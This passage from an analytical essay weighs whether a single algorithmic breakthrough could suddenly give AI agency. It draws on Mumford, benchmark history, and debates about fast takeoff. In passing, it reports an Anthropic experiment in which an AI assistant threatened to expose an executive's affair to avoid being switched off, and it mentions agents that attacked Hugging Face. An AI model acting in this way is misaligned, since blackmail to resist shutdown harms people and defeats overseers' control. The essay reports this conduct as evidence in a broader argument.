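The mathematician David Mumford thinks all these lists miss most of what makes up agency. Mumford (2026) argues in *AIs and Humans with Agency* that to do a human job, an AI has to collaborate with people, make plans with them and read their desires and emotions.

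He bases this on how children develop. At about four or five, they acquire a "theory of mind", the understanding that other people have thoughts and wishes. At about the same age, they begin to remember past events as sequences and to imagine future ones. They don't make complex plans, with sub-plans and alternatives, until adolescence. Over the same years, the brain insulates the long nerve fibres that link the frontal lobe, which handles planning, to the regions that handle the senses. The process takes about twenty years.

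Mumford compares a language model to the back of the brain, with the frontal lobe missing. He proposes an architecture with one central language model and many "heads", each of which would choose the actions for one workplace, starting as an apprentice. He doubts that deep learning is the right way to choose a sequence of actions, and suggests that Yann LeCun's JEPA may be the right way. JEPA learns to predict how a compressed description of a scene will change after an action. Mumford admits that training data for social situations would be hard to find, and wonders whether novels could help.

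The most direct reply is that models already do well on tests of theory of mind. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 both available points. In their sample question, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a shop, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know they are mouldy. Mumford answers that using what one has read to solve problems about people is different from learning one's own place among them.

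Agents have carried out long plans with very little social understanding. AlphaGo needed none, and Claude translated Bun into another programming language largely by comparing two programs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with one another, not with human colleagues. Children may develop planning and social understanding together because they grow up among people, so the fact that the two develop together doesn't show that planning depends on social understanding.

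One of Mumford's own examples is also evidence for the opposite view. In an Anthropic experiment, an AI office assistant learned from emails that the chief executive was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it when he planned to switch the assistant off. Blackmail requires some idea of what the victim fears. The assistant understood the executive well enough to threaten him, but it had no reason to care about him.

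His other example is stronger. Anthropic put an AI in charge of an office vending machine, and an employee asked it, as a joke, for a one-inch cube of tungsten. The AI assumed that many people would want one, ordered a supply of them and ran out of money. It could set a goal, place orders and serve customers, but it misjudged the people around it.

So Mumford seems to be right about a large class of jobs, though wrong about agency in general. For those jobs, he proposes an apprentice that gets to know its colleagues and remembers all its work with them, especially its mistakes. That requires long-term memory storage, the ability on which GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10.

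## The record of earlier algorithmic advances

The advance that step 3 predicts hasn't happened yet, so the best substitute for measuring it is the record of earlier advances. Four are worth comparing with it: the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the transformer, the agent scaffolds of 2023, and the training that made language models reason at length before they answer. Only the scaffolds, the ones people expected to supply agency, disappointed at first.

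### AlexNet

Before 2012, programs for recognising photographs mostly relied on features that people had designed, such as counts of edges running in each direction, and learned only how to combine them. AlexNet, a convolutional network, learned its own features from the photographs. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the previous year's winner.

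AlexNet's central idea was old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet's makers had over a million labelled photographs, graphics processors fast enough to train a large network on them, and newer training methods such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage it from memorising examples. Better training methods alone can matter a good deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network at its original size in 2022, modernising its training methods cut its error rate by 60 per cent.

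Convolutional networks took 23 years to have a wide effect, then less than three more to overtake a trained person's score on ImageNet. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 from 2011 to 2012. The second drop equals about four years of progress at the earlier pace, though a single year is weak evidence of that pace. Progress was steadier afterwards. By 2019, researchers had cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, an average of one halving every 15 months.

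### The transformer

Most leading language networks before 2017 were recurrent. A recurrent network, such as the LSTM, reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers that summarises what it has read. Early details tend to fade from the summary. Training is also slow, because the network can't process a token until it has finished the previous one.

The transformer processes each token by drawing directly on the other tokens instead of on a running summary, and in training it does this for all tokens at once. It uses attention, a learned weighting of tokens that had existed since 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks. In 2017, researchers at Google showed that a network could translate well with attention and no recurrence. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, so the transformer took about five years to reach the general public.

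To estimate what it was worth, Ho and colleagues collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that a model's prediction error, L, follows the formula

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data. Better algorithms enter the formula as if N and D grew by a fixed percentage every year. On this model, the computing needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The transformer cut it by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at that pace, but the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7. Ho and colleagues also estimated that larger models and more data produced 60 to 95 per cent of the total improvement, which leaves 5 to 40 per cent for algorithms.

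### Gains that grow with scale

The formula assumes that algorithms improve steadily every year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various small sizes and compared the computing each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at a fairly high error, and 29 times as much at a lower error, which takes more computing to reach.

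Extending both curves to the amount of computing that notable models used in 2023, they estimated that the transformer cut the requirement by a factor of 352. Their estimate for all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 is a factor of about 3,360, which is roughly

352 × 3.7 × 2.6.

The 3.7 comes from a 2022 correction to how developers divided computing between larger models and more text. The 2.6 covers the smaller improvements that could be estimated, including better activation functions and ways of encoding word order. A set of such changes, tested together on a small model and including the switch from the LSTM, produced a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

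On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the progress they could account for to the transformer, while Ho and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent to it. Their different assumptions could explain much of this gap. If an old idea becomes more valuable as models grow, and models grow every year, a formula like Ho's will count its increasing value as a stream of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers of the same modern type. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but stays about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

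The factor of 352 is far from certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the estimate extrapolates from experiments that used about 100,000 times less computing. Researchers have also spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve suggests.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single method can be worth more than all the small improvements of a decade, which supports step 3. But their result also weakens step 3, because most of the transformer's benefit arrived over six years, as companies paid for more computing, and an observer in 2017 would have seen a much smaller gain. A method that will eventually matter a great deal may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers may already have published the method that step 3 depends on.

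### Better data

Estimates of how fast AI software improves are extremely uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of how much less computing power companies need each year to reach the same ability, and they range from a factor of 1.1 to 300. Its own guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The factor of 3 that Genewein and colleagues used is within that range. Parker Whitfill has argued that estimates like Ho's could be far too high because they assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

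Even a correct figure for yearly efficiency gains wouldn't show how often new methods arrive. DeepSeek released its V3 model nearly six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. A tenfold yearly gain would make V3 about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Epoch's article suggests that much of the difference lies in the training data, which companies now filter heavily and partly generate with other models.

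Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effects of better models and better data separately. For models, they compared GPT-2's design with OLMo-2's, which has better optimisers, activation functions and other changes. For data, they compared a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. Better data made the larger difference, but they warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered.

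Step 3 is about new methods, so gains from data don't count towards it. Efficiency also doesn't measure everything a new method can do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay sceptical of claims of exponential efficiency gains, puts reinforcement learning and image input in a separate category because they change what a model can do as well as how efficiently it trains. An advance in agency would also belong in that category.

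### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

In the spring of 2023, many people thought they had found the breakthrough in agency. At the end of March, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published a scaffold called AutoGPT. The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released another, BabyAGI, a few days later.

BabyAGI kept a list of tasks. In each round, it prompted a language model to do the first task, then to write new tasks based on the result, and then to reorder the list. AutoGPT gave the model a set of commands, such as searching the web or saving a file, and required it to reply with a plan, a criticism of the plan and its next command. Researchers had already made language models alternate between reasoning and actions in 2022, so the approach wasn't entirely new, but BabyAGI and AutoGPT let anyone with some programming knowledge try it.

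AutoGPT was close to a direct test of the four-step argument. GPT-4 already had broad knowledge and good language skills, and the scaffold was meant to add planning, action and self-correction. Thousands of people tried it within weeks. The agents tended to repeat the same steps, drift away from the goal and run up bills without finishing the task.

AutoGPT's loop gave GPT-4 many chances to correct itself but didn't make it better at doing so. OpenAI had trained the model mainly to predict text and to give answers that people liked, and neither kind of training teaches a model much about recovering from a failed command. When AutoGPT asked for criticism of a plan, the criticism came from the same model that had chosen the plan. The standard GPT-4 could also take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, so AutoGPT had to summarise or discard most of the record of a long task. In METR's later records,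 GPT-4 failed most often by repeating actions that had already failed, which is consistent with this explanation.

Scaffolds later began to work mostly because models improved. Programming agents such as Claude Code, released in 2025, still run the same kind of loop, but companies now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools, and reward them when the whole task succeeds. Models can also take in far more text. Scaffolds have become better at preserving important information, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Researchers expected training to replace prompting in other areas too. A newsletter from August 2025, listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, predicted that setups in which several agents cooperate through elaborate prompts were unlikely to last, because companies would train the agents to work together.

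A scaffold therefore resembles the transformer in that its value depends on what it is used with. The same loop is nearly useless around a weak model but very useful around a strong one. This counts against the idea that agency is a separate part that someone can attach to a model with good language skills. It doesn't refute Ladish, who had listed scaffolds as only one of several possible routes. A defender of step 3 can also say that AutoGPT was the wrong advance and that the right one came eighteen months later.

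### Reasoning training

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December. Users had known since 2022 that a language model solves more problems if they ask it to write out its steps. OpenAI trained o1 to do this well by fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning and then using reinforcement learning to improve the steps it writes. This training lets o1 spend longer on harder problems.

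The method spread quickly. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. In its trend analysis, Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. That cutoff is less than six months after the preview of o1.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training computing would have produced the same gains as the method. It fits a curve that predicts a model's test score from the computing used to train it, then uses the curve to calculate how much GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a test of advanced science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much computing as it used. Across three science and mathematics tests, the central estimate is roughly 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The actual reasoning models probably took less than 20 per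 cent more computing to train than their predecessors.

Part of that gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, rather than during training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasons at length. Epoch AI compared its results with and without this extra reasoning, and attributes about half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. The gain was uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were hardly any better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

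### The 2024 jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them. The best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, when o1 came out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 90 per cent. At the earlier pace, a rise of 12.7 points would have taken about 1.6 years, and it took six months. (This is simple arithmetic, and Epoch doesn't publish the figure.)

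Reasoning training wasn't responsible for all of the increase, since the top score among models without it also rose in those six months, from 130.0 to 135.2. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that companies were also using more computing to produce each answer and doing more reinforcement learning in general, and that the effects of these changes are hard to separate because they happened together.

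The date of the acceleration also looks like a problem, because its 90 per cent interval ends in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. But the method may explain this. Epoch fitted two straight lines that had to meet, and if the best score suddenly jumps to a higher line, the fitted lines will meet before the jump. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which describes the work behind the index, also warns that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a single break.

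In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning training, and didn't require the lines to meet. When OpenAI released the preview of o1 in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The reasoning line then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other. By June 2026, 21 months later, it had reached 162, which would have taken the non-reasoning line more than four and a half years.

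The initial jump was modest, and most of the gain came from faster progress afterwards. It is unclear how much of that progress came from reasoning training, because Epoch classes every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, leaving no recent models without the training for comparison.

The index's units are also somewhat arbitrary, so "years of progress" means years of progress on this scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI abilities, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

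Reasoning training is the closest precedent on record for the advance that step 3 describes, and it sped up a trend that had begun years before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found a faster trend in three of four measures. One of these was METR's time horizons, so reasoning training did speed up progress in something close to agency. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. The fourth measure, based on a test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although the data on earlier models covered only about a year.

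### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for sudden jumps across the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. A jump is moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it equals at least 100. It is "robust" if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

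*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 case studies, and finds that 20 of the trends contained at least one jump of ten or more years' progress. It traces 88 such jumps to 63 events, but only ten of the events, including the first nuclear weapons, produced a jump that was both large and robust. Another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

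These counts don't measure how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose cases already suspected of being sudden. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this with a list of 50 technologies chosen without looking for jumps. It finds big discontinuities in 12 of them and guesses that closer study would confirm a third of those. That gives 4 in 50, or 8 per cent, and the essay suggests that even this may be too high.

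The same yardstick can be applied roughly to the advances in AI. The figures in the last column are arithmetic, and those for savings in computing use Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8.4 months:

| Advance | Measured gain | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Error from 25.8 to 16.4 per cent | 3.9 |
| Transformer, Ho and colleagues | 7.2 times less computing | 2.0 |
| Transformer at 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 352 times less computing | 5.9 |
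| Reasoning training, three tests | About 10 times less computing | 2.3 |
| Reasoning training, gap between Epoch's two lines | 4.7 points | 0.7 |
| All causes, June to December 2024 | 12.7 points | 1.6 |

None of these advances was worth ten years of progress, partly because AI improves so fast that ten years is an extremely high threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, ten years of progress would reduce it 20,000-fold. A jump worth two years could still surprise nearly everyone.

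But the table is a problem for step 3. If the next advance is worth one to six years of ordinary progress, it can close the gap in agency only if ordinary progress would have closed it within about six years anyway. The advance would close the gap sooner, but it wouldn't be the only way to close it.

The best answer from defenders of a sudden jump is that some abilities don't improve at all until someone finds the right method. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for long-term memory storage, and continuing that trend would never produce the ability. This answer works better for lasting memory than for agency, since METR's time horizons have been doubling for years. Steven Byrnes, who expects a sudden jump, also disputes that the history of invention counts against his view.

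### How soon another advance might come

AlexNet, the transformer and reasoning training arrived in 2012, 2017 and 2024. If advances of this size occur at random, on average about once every six years, the chance of at least one in any five-year period is about 57 per cent. Three events are a very small sample for estimating a rate, and picking out the successes afterwards makes the rate look more certain than it is. The estimate also covers large advances of any kind, while step 3 requires one that supplies agency.

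The pace may be changing. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. He isn't a neutral observer, because he runs a company that has raised $3 billion. AI may also speed up the search for new methods. Globaia reports that METR, in a 5 November 2026 assessment, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, although METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Faster engineering doesn't guarantee more new ideas, but if new methods also came twice as often, the chance of a large advance within five years would be about 81 per cent.

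Whether a new system would become generally capable as quickly as step 4 claims depends on the kind of advance. AlexNet and the transformer were new designs, and their makers trained them from random weights. A model with another new design could probably learn the old skills from the same data, but only after a long and expensive training run. Reasoning training and scaffolds build on an existing model. A company could apply an advance of this kind to its best model within months, and the model would probably keep most of its old skills.

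## Theoretical arguments about a sudden jump

No single advance since 2012 has matched ten years of earlier progress, so anyone who expects a sudden jump needs a reason to think the next advance will be different. Some people think today's networks already have a huge stock of skills that one new ability would put to use all at once. Others think today's networks are the wrong kind of program and that a far better kind has yet to be discovered. People often confuse these two ideas, but the new system would start out knowing a great deal under the first and very little under the second.

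### One missing insight or none

Eli Tyre starts from Yudkowsky's guess that zero to two breakthroughs the size of transformers remain. Tyre thinks the difference between zero and one is enormous, and describes what the world would look like in each case.

If superhuman general AI requires no further breakthrough, companies already have the methods to build it: transformers trained on internet text, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and training data written by other models. Each new model would handle longer tasks than the last, progressing from the level of an intern to that of a junior developer and eventually a great researcher. This might take only months or weeks inside one company, but models would still pass through every level in between. It would also require an enormous industrial effort, which governments could regulate.

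If one insight is missing, models could keep improving in particular fields but remain unable to do original science on their own until somebody has the insight and tries it. Tyre's examples of such an insight are a way for a model to rework its concepts from experience after release, or just a clever scaffold. The first system to use it might be as crude by the standards of its method as GPT-2 was among language models. But it would start with encyclopaedic knowledge, a vast working memory and superhuman speed, so it might already be the most capable being on the planet. Tyre thinks the change could take hours or days, and that regulators would struggle to prevent it because it depends on one researcher's insight.

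A commenter replied that a new method usually starts out bad and improves gradually. Reasoning training was arguably the biggest public breakthrough of the preceding year and a half, and OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, about ten months before it released the preview of o1. Companies also test new methods on small models before paying for a large training run. The commenter gave about a 10 per cent chance that a breakthrough would take AI from well below "very powerful" to that level within a month. They gave about a 40 per cent chance to a milder version, in which very powerful AI arrives while a method less than a year old is causing unusually fast progress.

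Tyre partly anticipated this reply. He accepts that the first version might not be very good, but thinks its makers would be tempted to scale it up immediately if it did something no earlier model could do.

By late 2026, the evidence looks more like a world in which no insight is missing. Time horizons have grown with successive models, and OpenAI has announced an automated "intern", the lowest rung on Tyre's ladder. A missing insight could still stop progress at a higher rung. Another commenter expected growth in computing power to slow to about a third of its present rate after 2028 to 2030. They expected small algorithmic improvements to slow soon afterwards, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. If agents still fell short of researchers by then, a breakthrough would become a relatively more likely way to close the gap.

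### A simple core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the most detailed case for a sudden jump. He thinks language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, however much their training or scaffold improves. Since people can do this, some algorithm can too, and he expects researchers to find one that is fairly simple and very different from a language model.

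He offers the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as proof that such an algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small, yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets without being modified for those tasks. Nobody knows how it works, although researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars studying it.

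From this he derives some startling numbers:

- Training a system of this kind to human level would take about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. He thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough.
- Once the method did anything impressive, it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. The authors of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, imagine millions of person-years of work over the same range.
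- The change would take two years at most, and possibly no time at all, if a single training run passed both levels.
- The method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, which from 2025 means between 2030 and 2050. He adds that nobody really knows.

The second number matters most for step 3, and it depends on a comparison with AlphaZero. A language model gains a lot of ability easily by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess, and would look useless for most of its development. On this view, any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so the hardest problems would already be solved by the time anyone noticed it.

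The cortex shows that an algorithm with human abilities exists, but his argument also requires that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route, a premise he says he won't argue for in the essay. One commenter also doubted that the cortex relies on any major undiscovered method. Several rival designs, including Mamba, have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale limits them all. If the brain's learning method were close to one that researchers already use, they might not recognise it in living cells.

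### Whether the first version would be weak

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded to *Foom & Doom 1* in a comment. He thinks people would build an inefficient version of the new method long before one that runs on a gaming card. Companies already own huge data centres and would use them to make the inefficient version work. He expects somebody to use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one card.

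He also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick results. The core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, but getting from the idea to current models took many years of work. Developers could also combine the new method with a language model, or train it partly by imitation, which would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability.

AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go without human games, rose from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. That seems to support Byrnes, but Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled amateur to a strongly superhuman player, a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, takes 30 to 300 times as much computing, if the program is designed well for each amount of computing. For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase in computing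 to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top humans. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

Another commenter made a related argument from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps right away, so the brain's algorithm must have developed in steps that were each useful. There might be 20 such steps, and researchers could find a few, build a mediocre system and spend years looking for the rest. A third commenter disagreed, because copying a finished machine is different from inventing it. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

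Byrnes answered that his claim concerns only the period after the method starts doing things that language models can't. This makes the claim easier to defend as language models improve, because a new method that has to outperform a 2026 agent to get noticed will be closer to complete by then than one that only had to outperform GPT-2. But the jump would also be smaller, because the world would already have the 2026 agent.

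Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about what would slow the new method once it worked. Greenblatt argues that the first working version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a brain uses in a lifetime, and that removing this inefficiency would take time. Byrnes expects that once somebody understands the main idea, researchers will quickly find the missing tricks in the neuroscience literature, which runs to some 100,000 papers. Nothing in the record of earlier advances supports Byrnes's expectation. AlexNet's central idea was 23 years old when AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, and most of the transformer's benefit took years to arrive.

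### Capability from computing power

Jacob Cannell also compares networks with brains, and also expects AGI soon, but he thinks there is no secret to find. His model from 2022 says that the ability of a well-designed network or brain depends mainly on the computing that goes into its learning:

P = C × T

Here C is the number of operations in each step, T is the number of steps in training or in growing up, and P is the total. A honey bee has about 10⁹ connections between its brain cells. Cannell lets each connection act 100 times a second, and the bee takes about 10⁶ seconds to mature, so T is 10⁸ and P is 10¹⁷. He then sets brains or parts of brains beside networks with similar totals:

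| Brain or region | P | Network | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | AlexNet, which labels photographs | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ | CLIP, an OpenAI vision model | 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ | GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ | none in 2022 | |

The largest training runs were getting close to the last row, so he expected systems as capable as people between 2026 and 2032 and gave a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2032. He allowed that new algorithms might be needed. But he thought ideas were easy to come up with and expensive to test, so researchers would find the ones they needed once they had enough computing.

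He denies that the human brain has a special design, for three reasons. Neuroscientists have looked for one and found none. Too few generations separate humans from their ape-like ancestors for evolution to have built a major new component. The main parts of the human brain also exist in other mammals, with similar functions, so ours looks like an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer.

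The model fits the broad trend, but it is easy to adjust. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a human, and Cannell explains its lack of technology by its faster growth and the few chances to use tools in the open sea. That may be right, but neither the whale's surroundings nor its lack of hands appears in P = C × T. His figure for the human brain also assumes that one operation in a brain is worth about 100 in a network, because few of the brain's connections are active at once. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of 100 would move the predicted date by little more than three years.

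GPT-4 has since provided a partial test of Cannell's model. Its training used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice Cannell's figure for a human brain, but it was a poor agent. Cannell can reply that he treats computing power as a limit on what is possible, so that the chance of AGI starts near zero below the brain's total and rises as projects go well past it. This reply reconciles the model with GPT-4's result, but it also means that no single failure before the 2030s can be much evidence against the model.

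If he is right, step 3 requires too much, because agency would emerge from more computing power and a series of improvements that researchers can find, rather than from a single advance. In a later discussion, he said GPT-4 was weak at planning because it lacked a few components that all intelligent brains have, and he expected researchers to add them soon.

### What the step from apes to humans shows

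Cannell's account of the brain bears on an older dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year.

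Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a machine with 95 per cent of the right technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. His main example was chimpanzees, which have nearly all of our brain design but have not got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He argued that natural selection can't have added many genes between them and us, so a small change in design must have opened up a huge range of abilities at once. He expected the economy to look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end, partly because regulations would keep weaker systems from doing much. For example, an AI that can design houses would still need permission to build them.

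Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or engineering, so their uselessness at both is little evidence of how hard it is to make a mediocre scientist. Companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and will build mediocre scientists as soon as they can. Yudkowsky accepted that the process is different but insisted that the example still shows that some small changes in design have very large effects.

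Cannell explains the same event without any change in design. Once human ancestors could talk well enough to pass on what they knew, each brain could learn from everyone who had lived before instead of only from its own lifetime. That change was sudden, but it can happen only once, and language models already benefit from it because they train on the accumulated text.

Thane Ruthenis, another forum writer, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if networks already have humanity's knowledge and lack only the right architecture for agency, a system that gets it could skip the centuries people needed to build up a culture, making the jump even sharper. This is very close to the four-step argument. He wrote in 2023, when scaffolds such as AutoGPT were failing. Language models have since become far better agents while still using transformers, so his claim that agency is beyond language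 models has held up poorly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on one relevant question to forecast, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability below 4 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's view by a factor of at least four, but it is only one of the many questions on which they differ, and success in a mathematics competition is far less than the end of the ordinary economy.

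In the same debate, the writer Gwern raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. GPT-3's error at predicting text followed a smooth trend, but hardly anyone had predicted from that trend that it would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. A smooth curve on one measure can therefore hide a jump in the abilities people care about. The objection applies less to METR's curve, the most important one for agency, because it measures completed work rather than prediction error. It still applies to abilities that METR's tasks don't test, such as judging which problems are worth solving.

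### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection to a sudden jump is that if a far better method existed, someone would already have found it, because the rewards are so large. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano and concedes part of it. He agrees that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but cites Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as exceptions. He adds that although nobody has claimed the million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, the proof need not be long and ugly.

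A different objection grants that the method exists and denies that it will come soon. A commenter on *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* thought that people who believe AGI needs a new paradigm should expect a much longer wait, perhaps centuries. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that something that has lasted t years so far will probably last about t more. More exactly, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

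x / (t + x).

Transformer-based language models are nine years old, so the chance that something equally revolutionary replaces them is 25 per cent within three years and 50 per cent within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent in about five years.

This is a sensible correction to "centuries", but it is weak evidence for step 3. The rule uses only the age of the last breakthrough and ignores any evidence specific to AI. It also gives the chance of a revolutionary method of any kind, and the next one might improve vision or memory but not agency.

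The essay also predicts that companies will ignore new paradigms as long as language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stopped, they would spend a few months trying existing ideas, and progress would then continue from where language models had left off, at about the same rate. On this view, AGI could depend on a new paradigm and still arrive without a jump, although steps 3 and 4 link the two.

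### Agency as evolution's oldest product

Neuroscience also gives a reason to think agency will be harder than the four steps assume. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* points out that purposeful behaviour appeared with the earliest animals. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have made animals so good at it that people hardly notice how difficult it is. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed nearly 40 years ago that it is comparatively easy to make computers play draughts like an adult and very hard to make them see and move like a one-year-old.

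The Transmitter article compares agency with vision. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and others that combine these responses. Engineers concluded that they could build machine vision from separate parts, such as one for finding edges and another for judging shape from shading. For decades, the resulting systems failed whenever the lighting changed or something hid part of an object. The article predicts similar disappointment for attempts to build agency by combining separate modules for perception, planning and action. The difficulty may lie in balancing several goals at once, as an animal must when it looks for food while avoiding predators.

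What happened to AutoGPT fits this warning against scaffolds. But the history of vision can also support step 3. One general learning method finally worked, given enough data and computing, and made the separate modules unnecessary. Agency could develop the same way, and reinforcement learning on whole tasks already looks like a start.

The age of an ability is also a poor guide to its difficulty. The roundworm *C. elegans* moves towards food with only about 10,000 connections between its nerve cells, so agency in the sense of pursuing a goal doesn't require a large brain. The four steps are about agency in Ladish's sense, which includes carrying out complex plans. Only humans have carried out plans as complex as running a company, and that ability is recent. Evolution's long head start is therefore a better argument that robots will have trouble in kitchens than that software agents will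 have trouble with a month-long project.

### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Byrnes thinks imitation is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. He contrasts language models with deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. He argues that a language model trained on text without grammar would never invent grammar. If he is right, language models should level off near the best human work, and surpassing it will require another method.

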